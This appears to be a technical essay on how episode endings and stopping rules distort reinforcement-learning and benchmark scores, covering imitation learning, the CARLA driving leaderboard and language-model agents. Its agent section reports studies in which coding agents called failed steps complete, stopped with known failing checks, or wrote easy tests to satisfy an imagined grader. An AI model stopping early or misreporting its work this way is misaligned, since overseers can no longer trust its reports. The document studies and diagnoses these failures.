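Episode length helped identify the failures. Agents trained with the positive form ran until the time limit and hardly ever succeeded. In GoToDoor, agents trained with the negative form had shorter episodes than those trained with the sum but succeeded slightly less often, because some took the nearest exit.

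### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, two small tasks in *DERAIL*, test directly for this bias. In both, the agent moves between two states for up to 10 steps and can end the episode only from the second state. The tasks differ only in their reward per step, which is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−.

An agent that never leaves gets 10 points in EarlyTerm+ and −10 in EarlyTerm−. One that leaves as soon as it can takes two steps and gets 2 and −2. An agent that acts at random lasts about 3.9 steps on average. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, always staying scores 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −3.3 in EarlyTerm−, while always leaving scores −0.3 and 1. An algorithm with a built-in preference for rewards of one sign will therefore do well on one task and badly on the other.

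*DERAIL* reports results for three implementations of the same published algorithm, GAIL, each trained with 15 random seeds. The versions in the imitation library and in Stable Baselines, the predecessor of Stable-Baselines3, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, from code by Justin Fu, did the opposite. On Hopper, the first two would have had an advantage unrelated to how well they imitate.

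An algorithm that learned from preferences performed at expert level in some runs and at random level in others. It compares clips of equal length, and in these tasks all such clips have the same total reward. The comparisons therefore gave it no information, and its reward function kept whatever sign it had when training began.

### Constant rewards in offline data

Li and colleagues' experiments with wrong rewards showed that recorded data can also make the reward unnecessary. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked for this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* before choosing datasets for testing preference learning. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of their results with AWR, an algorithm that copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better returns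 than expected.

| Data | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 2.5% |
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 87% |

The last column measures how much performance depends on the true reward:

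loss = (true − best of the others) / (true − worst of the others)

"The others" are the scores with average reward, with zero reward and from random actions. A negative result counts as zero. Shin and colleagues set 20% as the threshold for a useful dataset. The maze datasets pass easily because their recordings contain trips to many different places, and the algorithm needs a reward to determine which one to aim for.

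Early endings cannot explain the small loss on the medium HalfCheetah data. Shin and colleagues attribute such results to the similarity between offline algorithms and behaviour cloning, and they show that AWR with zero reward is exactly behaviour cloning. Comparing the two uninformative rewards helps to separate copying from survival, because zero reward produces only copying, while a positive constant also favours actions that keep the episode going. The average reward beat zero reward on all five Hopper datasets but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets. These results are averages of three runs, so the pattern is only suggestive. The largest relative gap is on the random Hopper data, where training with a constant reward worked as well as training with the true reward.

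A loss of zero does not always mean that a constant reward solves the task, because the algorithm may also learn poorly with the true reward. On the expert Hopper data, AWR scored 572 with the true reward and 617 with the average reward, both less than a fifth of the expert return of 3,234.

Shin and colleagues also built a version of CartPole in which every episode lasts 200 steps, even if the pole swings below the track, so the ending gives no information about the task. In ordinary CartPole, the episode ends when the pole tips too far, so surviving requires balancing and spinning is impossible. Using one set of random recordings plus preferences, they trained one policy to balance the pole and two to spin it in opposite directions. The balancing policy kept the pole up for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. One spinning policy turned the pole the right way for 190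 steps, up from 72.

### Fixed-length tasks and the imitation library

By default, the imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or preference learning on a task with variable episode lengths. According to its documentation, an algorithm can succeed in CartPole, or in MountainCar, where reaching the top of a hill ends the episode, by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. The check does not apply to behaviour cloning or to DAgger, in which the expert labels states the policy reaches. Both learn from individual steps and so cannot use the ending. The documentation also describes DAC as an incomplete remedy, because the absorbing state lets all algorithms exploit the ending equally well but does not hide it.

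The library's developers recommend fixed-length tasks instead and provide some in a companion package. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes versions of standard tasks without episode boundaries or other clues to the reward, such as an on-screen score.

Researchers took similar precautions earlier. In the simulated robot tasks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), falling over led to a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the agent had to learn that penalty from feedback. In the Atari games, the agent got no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, although the game still restarted.

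Even when the endings of episodes are hidden, the restart can be a clue. PavelCz (2022), a developer working on seals, joined successive episodes with an extra zero-reward step, but noted that the observations in that step still reveal the reset. Burda and colleagues hid the endings from agents that earned reward only for seeing things they could not predict. The agents still avoided dying, because death took them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

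Some algorithms do well even when every episode has the same length. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested the algorithms in the *imitation* library on seals tasks, which have a fixed horizon. On Hopper, GAIL scored 2,671 and AIRL 2,675, compared with 2,631 for the expert. In such tasks a constant reward favours no behaviour over any other, so these scores are good evidence that the algorithms learned from the demonstrations. AIRL uses the same sum of two logarithms that failed on Hopper in Wang's experiments, which suggests that the endings caused that failure, although the two set-ups differ in other ways. On Ant, AIRL scored −110 and the expert 2,408, so something other than early termination must have caused the low score.

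### Endings as legitimate information

Real robots fall, so an engineer training one to walk has no reason to hide falls from the learning algorithm. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) openly uses termination as a one-bit failure signal while an agent learns to reach goals. It builds on a method that learns which future states tend to follow an action. That method overestimates risky actions because it compares the futures that occurred without accounting for those that failure cut off. Correcting for the missing futures improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks.

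How much an early ending reveals about the task depends on the rule that triggers it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* considers a human supervisor who can stop the robot. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, a policy that is never stopped must be the best policy. But if the supervisor stops only one kind of mistake, many bad policies also avoid being stopped. In the lunar lander task, for instance, the supervisor intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid interventions kept the craft away from the ground. A method that also stayed close to an earlier policy, which had been copied imperfectly from demonstrations, landed successfully.

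In the experiment where interventions ended the episode but added no penalty, the lander started with that earlier policy and should have kept it. Instead, it learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate fell sharply. The paper's remedy is to treat each intervention as a truncation during training, but it should still count as a failure in an evaluation log.

The imitation library lets users override its check and names three situations in which this may be appropriate:

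- The experiment studies the bias itself, for example by comparing fixed and variable lengths.
- A software test only has to confirm that the code runs on such tasks.
- The ending condition is trivial and the target behaviour complex, such as a robot that must not fall over while it solves a Rubik's cube. The researchers should then disclose prominently that the ending provides information.

Whether researchers should use the ending condition therefore depends on what they are claiming. If they want to show that a robot can walk, they may use any information the robot will have in practice. If they want to show that an algorithm inferred the goal from five demonstrations, they need to know how well it would have done without the demonstrations. Control runs can measure how much the ending condition contributed, which readers can't learn from disclosure alone.

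### Three control runs

Each control should use as many random seeds as the main experiment and the same record of lengths, endings and behaviour.

1. **Constant reward.** Replace the learned reward with +1 per step. Keep the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the amount of training and the ending rule, and use no demonstrations or preferences.
2. **Flipped sign.** Do the same with −1 per step.
3. **Fixed horizon.** Go back to the learned reward, but switch off early endings in both training and testing, and hide any resets. Train another policy on the true reward under the same conditions, to check that the task is still learnable.

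The second control flips the sign of the constant. To test the effect of a learned reward's sign, an evaluator can subtract a constant large enough to make the reward negative at every step, which preserves the ranking of the steps. Multiplying the reward by −1 would be a different test, because it would also make the least expert-like steps the most valuable.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
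| +1 scores as well as the learned reward | Staying alive is enough for this score, so it is no evidence that the algorithm learned the goal |
| −1 scores as well as the learned reward | Ending the episode quickly is enough |
| Both constants score much lower, and the learned reward still works with a fixed horizon | The algorithm probably learned the goal from the demonstrations or preferences |
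| Both constants score much lower, but with a fixed horizon only the true reward works | The algorithm relied on the ending for part of the task, such as staying upright |
| With a fixed horizon, even the true reward fails | The task is too hard to learn without early endings, and the third control is inconclusive |

The evaluator should compare the fixed-horizon score with an expert score measured over the same fixed horizon, since disabling early termination can change how much a fall lowers the score. For offline data, the evaluator should add a run with zero reward, because a good score with a reward of +1 could come from copying good recordings.

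Many results will fall between these cases, and the constant-reward score can then serve as the zero point of the scale. Suppose an imitator scores 2,000 on ordinary Hopper, where the expert scores 3,000 and random actions score close to zero. That looks like two thirds of expert performance. If a constant reward already gives 1,000, the imitator has covered half of the remaining distance:

(2,000 − 1,000) / (3,000 − 1,000) = 50%

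## Scores that reward stopping early: the CARLA driving benchmark

Stopping early can also raise a policy's score after training is over. In a 2024 driving competition, the leading cars scored more by parking after a kilometre or two than they would have by continuing towards their destination. The teams had programmed the stop themselves, so it did not result from the training method, which for many of the policies was imitation of an expert driver. The same stop would have raised the score of any accident-prone driver, however it had learned to drive.

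The competition runs on CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. On the CARLA Leaderboard, a car follows set routes through simulated towns and meets staged hazards, such as a parked car's door opening or an ambulance coming up from behind.

### Route completion times infraction penalty

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the score for one route as

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

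Route completion is the percentage of the route's length that the car has covered. The infraction penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that hits two vehicles and still finishes scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

Some events end the route at once, including straying more than 30 metres from it and taking no action for 180 simulated seconds. The rules attach no penalty factor to these events. A car can therefore stand still until the route ends and keep the score it had.

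Hopper's return is also a product of a survival factor and a behaviour factor. But its reward per step does not fall just because the episode goes on, whereas CARLA's infraction penalty falls over the episode because it includes every infraction since the start.

### Where the score peaks

Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate of r per kilometre, each with penalty factor p, on a route of L kilometres. After x kilometres its score is

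100 × (x / L) × p^(r × x)

The first part grows in a straight line and the second shrinks exponentially. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives 1/x = r × ln(1/p), so the score peaks at

x = 1 / (r × ln(1/p))

At that point the infraction penalty has dropped to 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the values of r and p. Stopping early raises the score if the peak comes before the end of the route, which happens when the car would commit more than 1/ln(1/p) infractions over the full route. For collisions with vehicles, this threshold is about two.

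A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre (r = 1, p = 0.6) on a 12.39-kilometre route scores highest if it stops after 1.96 kilometres. It scores about 5.8 out of 100 by stopping there and about 0.2 by driving to the end.

Real collisions are less regular. If they happen at random at the same average rate, a few runs with unusually few collisions raise the mean score, and the best stopping point moves to 2.5 kilometres. The expected scores are then 7.4 for stopping and 0.7 for finishing, which still differ by a factor of ten.

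### Parking after one kilometre

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated this optimum for their own entry, TransFuser++, a policy trained by imitation. They estimated that each kilometre multiplied its penalty by 0.43, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 kilometres. For the competition, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. The entry came first in one track and second in the other.

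They also measured the effect on CARLA's 20 official validation routes, all in one simulated town, Town13. The routes average 12.39 kilometres and contain about 100 staged hazards each. The table gives averages over three evaluations. PDM-Lite is the rule-based expert that supplied the demonstrations, and it reads the positions of other cars directly from the simulator.

| Driver | Stops after 1 km | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score | Normalised score |
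|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | no | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| TransFuser++, Town13 withheld | no | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| TransFuser++, Town13 withheld | yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| PDM-Lite | no | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 | 61.55 |

Parking multiplied the driving score by five in one case and by more than three in the other, with no change in how the car drove. The infraction penalty is no better a measure of safety. UniAD, another driving model, covered 1.4% of the distance but had a penalty of 0.49, better than the expert's 0.44.

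CARLA calculates the driving score for each route and then averages, so multiplying the averages in the table does not give the same result. In the first row, 68.5 × 0.04 is 2.7, but the driving score is 0.96, evidently because the car collected the most infractions on the routes where it got furthest.

The last column is the remedy that Zimmerlin and colleagues propose. It replaces the infraction penalty with a penalty per kilometre:

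normalised score = route completion × Π p^(number of infractions / kilometres driven)

At a steady infraction rate, the second factor doesn't change with distance, so the score rises linearly as the car drives and is highest at the destination. Both versions of TransFuser++ therefore score higher on this measure when they keep driving. The measure also multiplies every penalty factor by 0.2, to keep scores in a similar range to the old ones.

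None of the good entries completed much more than 18% of the secret competition routes, and Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion alone does not show that stopping was deliberate, because a car that gets stuck also leaves most of its route unfinished. For TransFuser++, stopping early was clearly deliberate, because the policy covers at least half the distance when it is not stopped early.

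### Tuning the stopping distance

*CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which won the sensor track, is equally open about stopping early. Its policy drives from camera images and, after a fixed distance, stops once the steering wheel is nearly straight. Without the steering condition, it might have parked in the middle of a junction, where other cars could hit it.

The competition routes were secret, so the team could only estimate the best stopping distance and tried several on the official server. Stopping after 1,300 metres scored 3.93, after 1,800 metres 4.49, after 2,100 metres 6.87 (the winning score) and after 2,400 metres 6.35.

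Some of that was luck. When Renz and colleagues later submitted the same policy three more times at each of the two longest distances, it averaged 5.87 and 5.8, with standard deviations above 0.8. The steady-rate formula also predicts a much flatter peak. If 2,100 metres were the true optimum, stopping at 1,300 would lower the score by only about 9%. Even so, changing a setting unrelated to driving skill changed the score by about as much as the top entries differed from each other.

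### The 2.1 formula

CARLA changed the score in March 2025, with Leaderboard 2.1. The organisers said participants had worked out that getting a high score meant ending the simulation partway, which they considered "against the spirit of the leaderboard". Entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their cars. The routes and hazards stayed the same.

According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score is still completion times penalty, but now

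infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ c × number of infractions)

where c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The first infraction costs about as much as before. One collision with a vehicle gives a penalty of 0.59 instead of 0.60. Ten of them give 0.125 instead of 0.006.

The organisers describe the new penalty as linear. Strictly, only its denominator is, but that is enough for their purpose. At a steady rate the score after x kilometres is

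100 × (x / L) / (1 + c × r × x)

and its slope is (100 / L) / (1 + c × r × x)², which is always positive. Driving on always raises the score. The table compares the formulas for the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre.

| Distance driven (km) | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| 12.39 (finish) | 0.2 | 10.3 |

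But the new score flattens out. The second half of the route adds only about one point, and this car's score cannot exceed 100 / (L × c × r), here 11.5, however long the route is.

### A clean route with trouble ahead

CARLA's announcement says that the early stopping strategy "will no longer be valid". This is true if the infraction rate is steady, but real routes have easy and hard stretches, and a policy that can predict a hard stretch may still score higher by stopping before it.

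Suppose a car has driven 11.5 of the 12.39 kilometres without an infraction, and the last stretch includes a left turn across heavy traffic. If it parks, it scores 92.8. If it drives on, it scores 100 with a clean turn and 58.8 if it hits a vehicle and then finishes, so its average score is 100 − 41.2q, where q is the probability of a collision. When q is 50%, that average is 79.4, about 13 points less than the score for parking. Parking has the higher average score whenever q is above about 17%.

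The old formula had almost the same break-even point, 18%, so the revision did not fix this case. Version 2.0 also rewarded bad drivers for stopping early, but under version 2.1 mainly good drivers can gain from it. A car that has already hit ten vehicles would now score 11.6 by parking at the same spot, 12.5 by finishing cleanly and 11.5 by finishing after another collision, so it should stop only if the chance of a collision is above about 89%. Zimmerlin and colleagues' normalised score has the same flaw, with a break-even point of about 46% for the clean car.

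To exploit this, a policy has to predict trouble ahead fairly well, which is much harder than counting kilometres. An evaluator can still check for it using the Leaderboard's output file, which records each infraction and its position, the route's length and why the route ended. With this information, the evaluator can calculate what the car would have scored by stopping at any earlier point, under either formula. If many routes end with a blocked car just before a hard junction, the recordings are worth watching.

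### Long routes since the change

Under any of these formulas, it helps to look at completion and infractions separately, as researchers do with return and cost in constrained tasks. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) separates them to show whether a planner scores badly because it makes too little progress or breaks the rules.

The official server had closed to submissions by December 2024, according to *ETA* (2025). It was still inactive when Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) ran the tests reported in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. They used the Town13 validation routes with the 2.1 formula and no early stopping. They gave TransFuser++ an extra input, a collision-risk signal that a network computes from the last few seconds of video. The improved version of this network learned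 to locate the moment of danger within a clip. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Version of TransFuser++ | Collisions per km | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.647 | 39.3% | 0.182 | 4.44 |
| Fine-tuned, first risk signal | 1.871 | 36.2% | 0.187 | 4.44 |
| Fine-tuned, improved signal | 1.609 | 41.9% | 0.217 | 5.07 |
| Trained from scratch, improved signal | 1.583 | 46.4% | 0.199 | 4.88 |

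The first two rows have the same driving score, but the second car drove a shorter distance and crashed 14% more often per kilometre. Its infraction penalty is still slightly better. The penalty is an average over routes, so a few routes that end almost at once, before many infractions can occur, can raise it. Collisions per kilometre is the more reliable figure to compare.

The car trained from scratch went furthest and had the fewest collisions per kilometre, yet it scored lower than the fine-tuned car. Koran and colleagues attribute the lower score to other infractions. Someone who mainly cares about crashes would choose the car trained from scratch, although the difference in collisions is small given that there were only three runs. There is better evidence that the fine-tuned car outscores the original. When Koran and colleagues paired the results by route, it scored an average of 0.63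 points higher (p = 0.016).

Under the 2.1 score, cars that crash this often gain little by finishing their routes. If the original car's infractions were all collisions with vehicles and happened at a steady rate, it would score 5.9 at its actual route completion and 6.5 if it reached every destination. If it collided half as often but drove no farther, it would score 10.3.

Other recent work keeps the 2.0 penalties and adds the normalised score. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) introduced TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++. On Town13, which was withheld from training, its driving score rose from 1.08 to 2.65 while completion fell from 50.2% to 39.7%. They state in *Supplementary Material for LEAD* that they did not use early stopping, which could have produced the same pattern. The normalised score also rose, from 2.12 to 4.04, so TFv6 seems to drive more safely per kilometre.

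Part of the lower completion probably comes from a separate weakness. TFv6 steers less strongly towards the route markers than its predecessor, which reduces collisions but makes it worse at finding its way back after a detour. The run ends if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports the opposite pattern for a planner that receives the exact positions of nearby objects. With Town13 in its training data, the planner completed 90.6% of the distance, close to the expert's 92.35%, but its normalised score was 28.6 against the expert's 61.55. Infractions account for almost the whole gap in score, so getting the planner to drive further would improve its score very little.

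### Short routes

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using short routes. The benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 kinds of hazard. They are meant to test each skill separately and to reduce the noise that multiplied penalties create. In the paper's example, three drives each complete 90% of a long route. They run zero, one and two red lights, and score 90, 63 and 44.1.

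Bench2Drive keeps the multiplied penalties, but a car can rarely commit more than one or two infractions in 150 metres. If the hazard is halfway along, a car that parks in front of it scores 50, while one that hits another vehicle and carries on scores 60. Parking can still score higher if the hazard is near the end. The benchmark therefore also reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the car reaches the destination with no infractions, so parking in front of the hazard always counts as a failure.

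Since every success scores 100, the two figures together give the average score on the failed routes:

100 × (driving score − success rate) / (100 − success rate)

The table applies this to results that Nguyen and colleagues list. TFv5 is their name for TransFuser++, and LEAD is their modified version of the PDM-Lite expert.

| Driver | Driving score | Success rate | Average score on failed routes |
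|---|---|---|---|
| TFv5 | 83.5 | 67.3% | 50 |
| TFv6 | 95.2 | 86.8% | 64 |
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 92.3% | 61 |
| LEAD | 96.8 | 96.6% | 6 |

The two experts have nearly the same driving score but fail in different ways. PDM-Lite's failures score about as much as a finished route with one collision. LEAD fails on only seven or eight routes, but scores almost nothing on them, so it must have covered very little of the distance or piled up infractions. (Some may not be the driver's fault, since Jia and colleagues give a zero when the simulator crashes.)

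Nguyen and colleagues say there is a gap between TFv6's driving score and its success rate because an infraction near the end of a short route has little impact. That is true of a failure that ends the route, but a collision multiplies the whole score by 0.6 wherever it happens. The gap arises because the driving score, unlike the success rate, gives partial credit for a flawed run.

Short routes also don't show how a car copes with a long drive. HiP-AD, a camera-only model, beats TFv5 on Bench2Drive by 86.8 to 83.5. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark with routes of about 2 kilometres, HiP-AD scores 7 and TFv5 scores 23. HiP-AD's training data were tailored to Bench2Drive, which may explain part of the reversal, but errors also have more time to build up on a longer route. If LEAD's 96.6% success rate were also its chance of handling each hazard cleanly on the Town13 routes, and the outcomes were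 independent, it would get through a hundred hazards without an infraction about 3% of the time.

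## Language models that run out of tokens or stop too soon

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to solve maths problems or write software. The model is the policy, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode is one response or, for an agent that uses tools, a series of turns. It ends when the model stops or reaches a limit on tokens, turns or time. The reward usually depends on whether the final result is correct, not on whether the episode reached a limit.

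Unlike a hopper that survives to its time limit, a language model that reaches its token limit has usually not given an answer yet, so it normally fails. The token limit therefore works like an implicit terminal constraint, even though the cut-off is a truncation.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) compares three responses from a small model, Qwen3-8B, to a question asking for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The first gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. The second made an arithmetic error, rejected 97 and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing 43 when it reached the 4,096-token limit. Agents can also fail by stopping too soon, for instance by submitting a program with features missing.

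A single accuracy figure merges these failures. The table shows three invented models on 100 tasks each.

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cut off by the limit | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Stopped before the work was done | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Finished but wrong | 5 | 7 | 31 |

All three models score 60%. Model 1 needs a higher token limit or shorter reasoning, model 2 needs to work longer before stopping, and model 3 needs to get better at the tasks.

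Many model services return a stop reason with each response, typically "stop" if the model finished and "length" if it hit the token limit. The evaluator should log the stop reason separately from correctness, because an unfinished response can already contain the answer. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), extraction procedures recovered the correct answer from 31.8% of the responses that hit a 512-token limit.

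### Cut-off answers in training

*DAPO* (2025), a training method for reasoning models, shows how cutting responses off at a token limit can disturb training. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each question (here 16) and compares each reward with the group's average. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. If 8 of the 16 responses are correct, 4 are wrong and 4 hit the limit, the average reward is 0, and training makes the tokens of the cut-off responses less likely, just as it does for the wrong ones. This penalty adds noise because some of the cut-off responses may have contained sound reasoning that needed a few hundred more tokens.

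Pardo and colleagues' remedy for timeouts was to estimate the reward still to come, but GRPO has no value function to supply that estimate. DAPO's "overlong filtering" instead leaves cut-off responses out of the update. A second device, a graded penalty, discourages long responses before they reach the limit. For a response of n tokens, the penalty is

0, if n is at most 16,384;

(16,384 − n) / 4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480;

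−1, if n is larger.

The algorithm adds this to the reward for correctness. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and one that ends just before the limit gets almost 0.

The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, averaging scores over 32 attempts. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time. The filter raised the score from 30 to 36, an unrelated change raised it to 38, and the graded penalty then raised it to 41. The full method reached 50, so the filter and the penalty account for 9 of the 20 points gained. Each gain depends on which changes were already in place, and the penalty's 3 points are equivalent to only about one problem.

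The benefit may not carry over to other settings. *VL Norm* (2025) tested each method with a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a number puzzle, and found neither effective. The filter produced the longest responses, probably because the model no longer lost reward for running past the limit. The penalty produced the shortest, which limited exploration. Filtering removes noise but also the incentive to finish within the limit, so an evaluator should check how often a model trained this way reaches the limit.

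### How agents' runs end

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an early breakdown of how runs ended for 27 language models on eight agent tasks. It classifies each run as completed, context limit exceeded, invalid format, invalid action or task limit exceeded. In lateral-thinking puzzles, 82.5% of runs exceeded the task limit, a category that includes runs that kept repeating themselves. In household tasks, 64.1% ended with an invalid action. "Completed" means only that the run ended normally, so it covers successes, wrong answers and runs that the agent stopped too soon.

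In more recent tests, agents usually end their own failed runs. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out who pays for a walker and ordering it. Of 1,053 runs that did not achieve every required outcome, 744 ended because the agent called the "finish" tool and 219 because it reached the limit of 150 actions.

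Some models mostly stopped early, while others often ran out of actions. All 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the 150-action limit, while a model called Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. More actions might help Inkling but would probably do little for Gemini.

An exit reason does not show why the agent stopped. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini a verified sequence of steps for each case, the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. Gemini could carry out the steps but often failed to work out which ones were needed, and simply telling it to continue would not address that failure.

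Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, found a similar pattern in programming. They gave nine models chains of 5 to 15 software tasks, with two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. They also classified a sample of the agents' final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

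An agent's own reports help separate stopping early from finishing with a wrong result, but they are unreliable. When an agent reported success without reservations, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The evaluator has to check the work for missing parts instead of relying on the agent's account.

Fu's explanation, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, is that agents guess what a grader will check, write a few easy tests and stop once these pass. It is based on Fu's own experience of training such agents, without measured rates. Zeng and colleagues' failure analysis partly supports the explanation, since agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task on web-page layout, an agent passed every public test but failed on a feature that had 2 public tests and 22 hidden ones. This evidence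 does not show that the agents were trying to satisfy an imagined grader, because they may have misread the specification and written tests that repeated the mistake.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, measured both how long agents worked and how much they achieved. They analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours that scores work in progress. Agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the budget. At any moment,

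average progress of all runs = share still working × average progress of those still working

This is the step-by-step formula for return, with progress in place of reward. Progress slowed sharply between the early and late parts of the budget. Runs that had ended accounted for 28% of the slowdown, measured on a log scale. The table shows four of the seven models. Both gains exclude the first 5% of the budget.

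| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median budget used | Gain per full budget | Gain per budget's worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

Of the seven models, Gemini and GPT-5.5 gain the least per full budget but the most per unit of work. Their rate is high partly because they stop before progress slows. When all seven are compared over the same early period, from 5% to 20% of the budget, these two rank first and third, so they also seem to work faster.

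Runs that stopped early still missed out on points. Zheng and colleagues compared them with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores but kept working. Those that kept working gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline.

An evaluator can also make early stopping impossible. In *PaperBench* (2025), where agents try to replicate AI research, most models used a "submit" tool to end the task early. *PaperBench* also includes a version of the agent software without this tool, so the agent has to work for all the time available. This resembles switching off Hopper's ending rule. However, forcing an agent to continue can damage finished work, so the evaluator should save the result at the point where the agent wanted to stop.

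Some agents keep working after they have solved the task. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers waited until a coding agent's own test first passed, then asked whether it would submit its work. It chose to submit in 6–7% of cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, its code already passed the hidden tests. A run that reaches the limit may therefore contain a finished solution.

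### Rerunning with a higher limit

A budget sweep runs the same tasks under several token limits. If the model hits a limit of 256 tokens on a task but answers correctly with 1,024, the limit caused the error. If it finishes within the limit and gives a wrong answer, more tokens will not help. If it still hits the largest limit, the cause of the failure remains unknown.

In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the token limit from 256 to 1,024 corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong, so cut-offs had been a major cause of error. In another experiment, with 1,319 questions, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected no answers and made one wrong, so cut-offs explain almost none of the errors left at 1,024 tokens.

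The token limit needed depends on the model and the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off under 1% of responses on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but up to 11% on AIME. Hidden reasoning can also count towards the limit. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 8,000 tokens for an economics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out before completing its answer in three of six pilot calls.

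Rankings can change with the token limit too. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. With 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest score of the four models, at 94.9%.

On MATH-500, which model was most accurate also depended on which responses were counted. With a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS had the highest accuracy over all problems, about 71%, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models finished, with 86.7%. Using only these shared problems reduces survivor bias, though they are still easier than average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen-3 still hit the 4,096-token limit on 59.7% of questions, so the limits tested were too low to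 diagnose most of its failures.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found answers that changed from right to wrong as the limit rose, even among finished responses. They attributed this to overthinking, but small variations in the software running the model are a simpler and more likely explanation. The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, and the limit was a software setting, so a response that finishes within 512 tokens should be identical under a limit of 4,096. Repeating the test at one limit would show how many answers change because of these variations alone.

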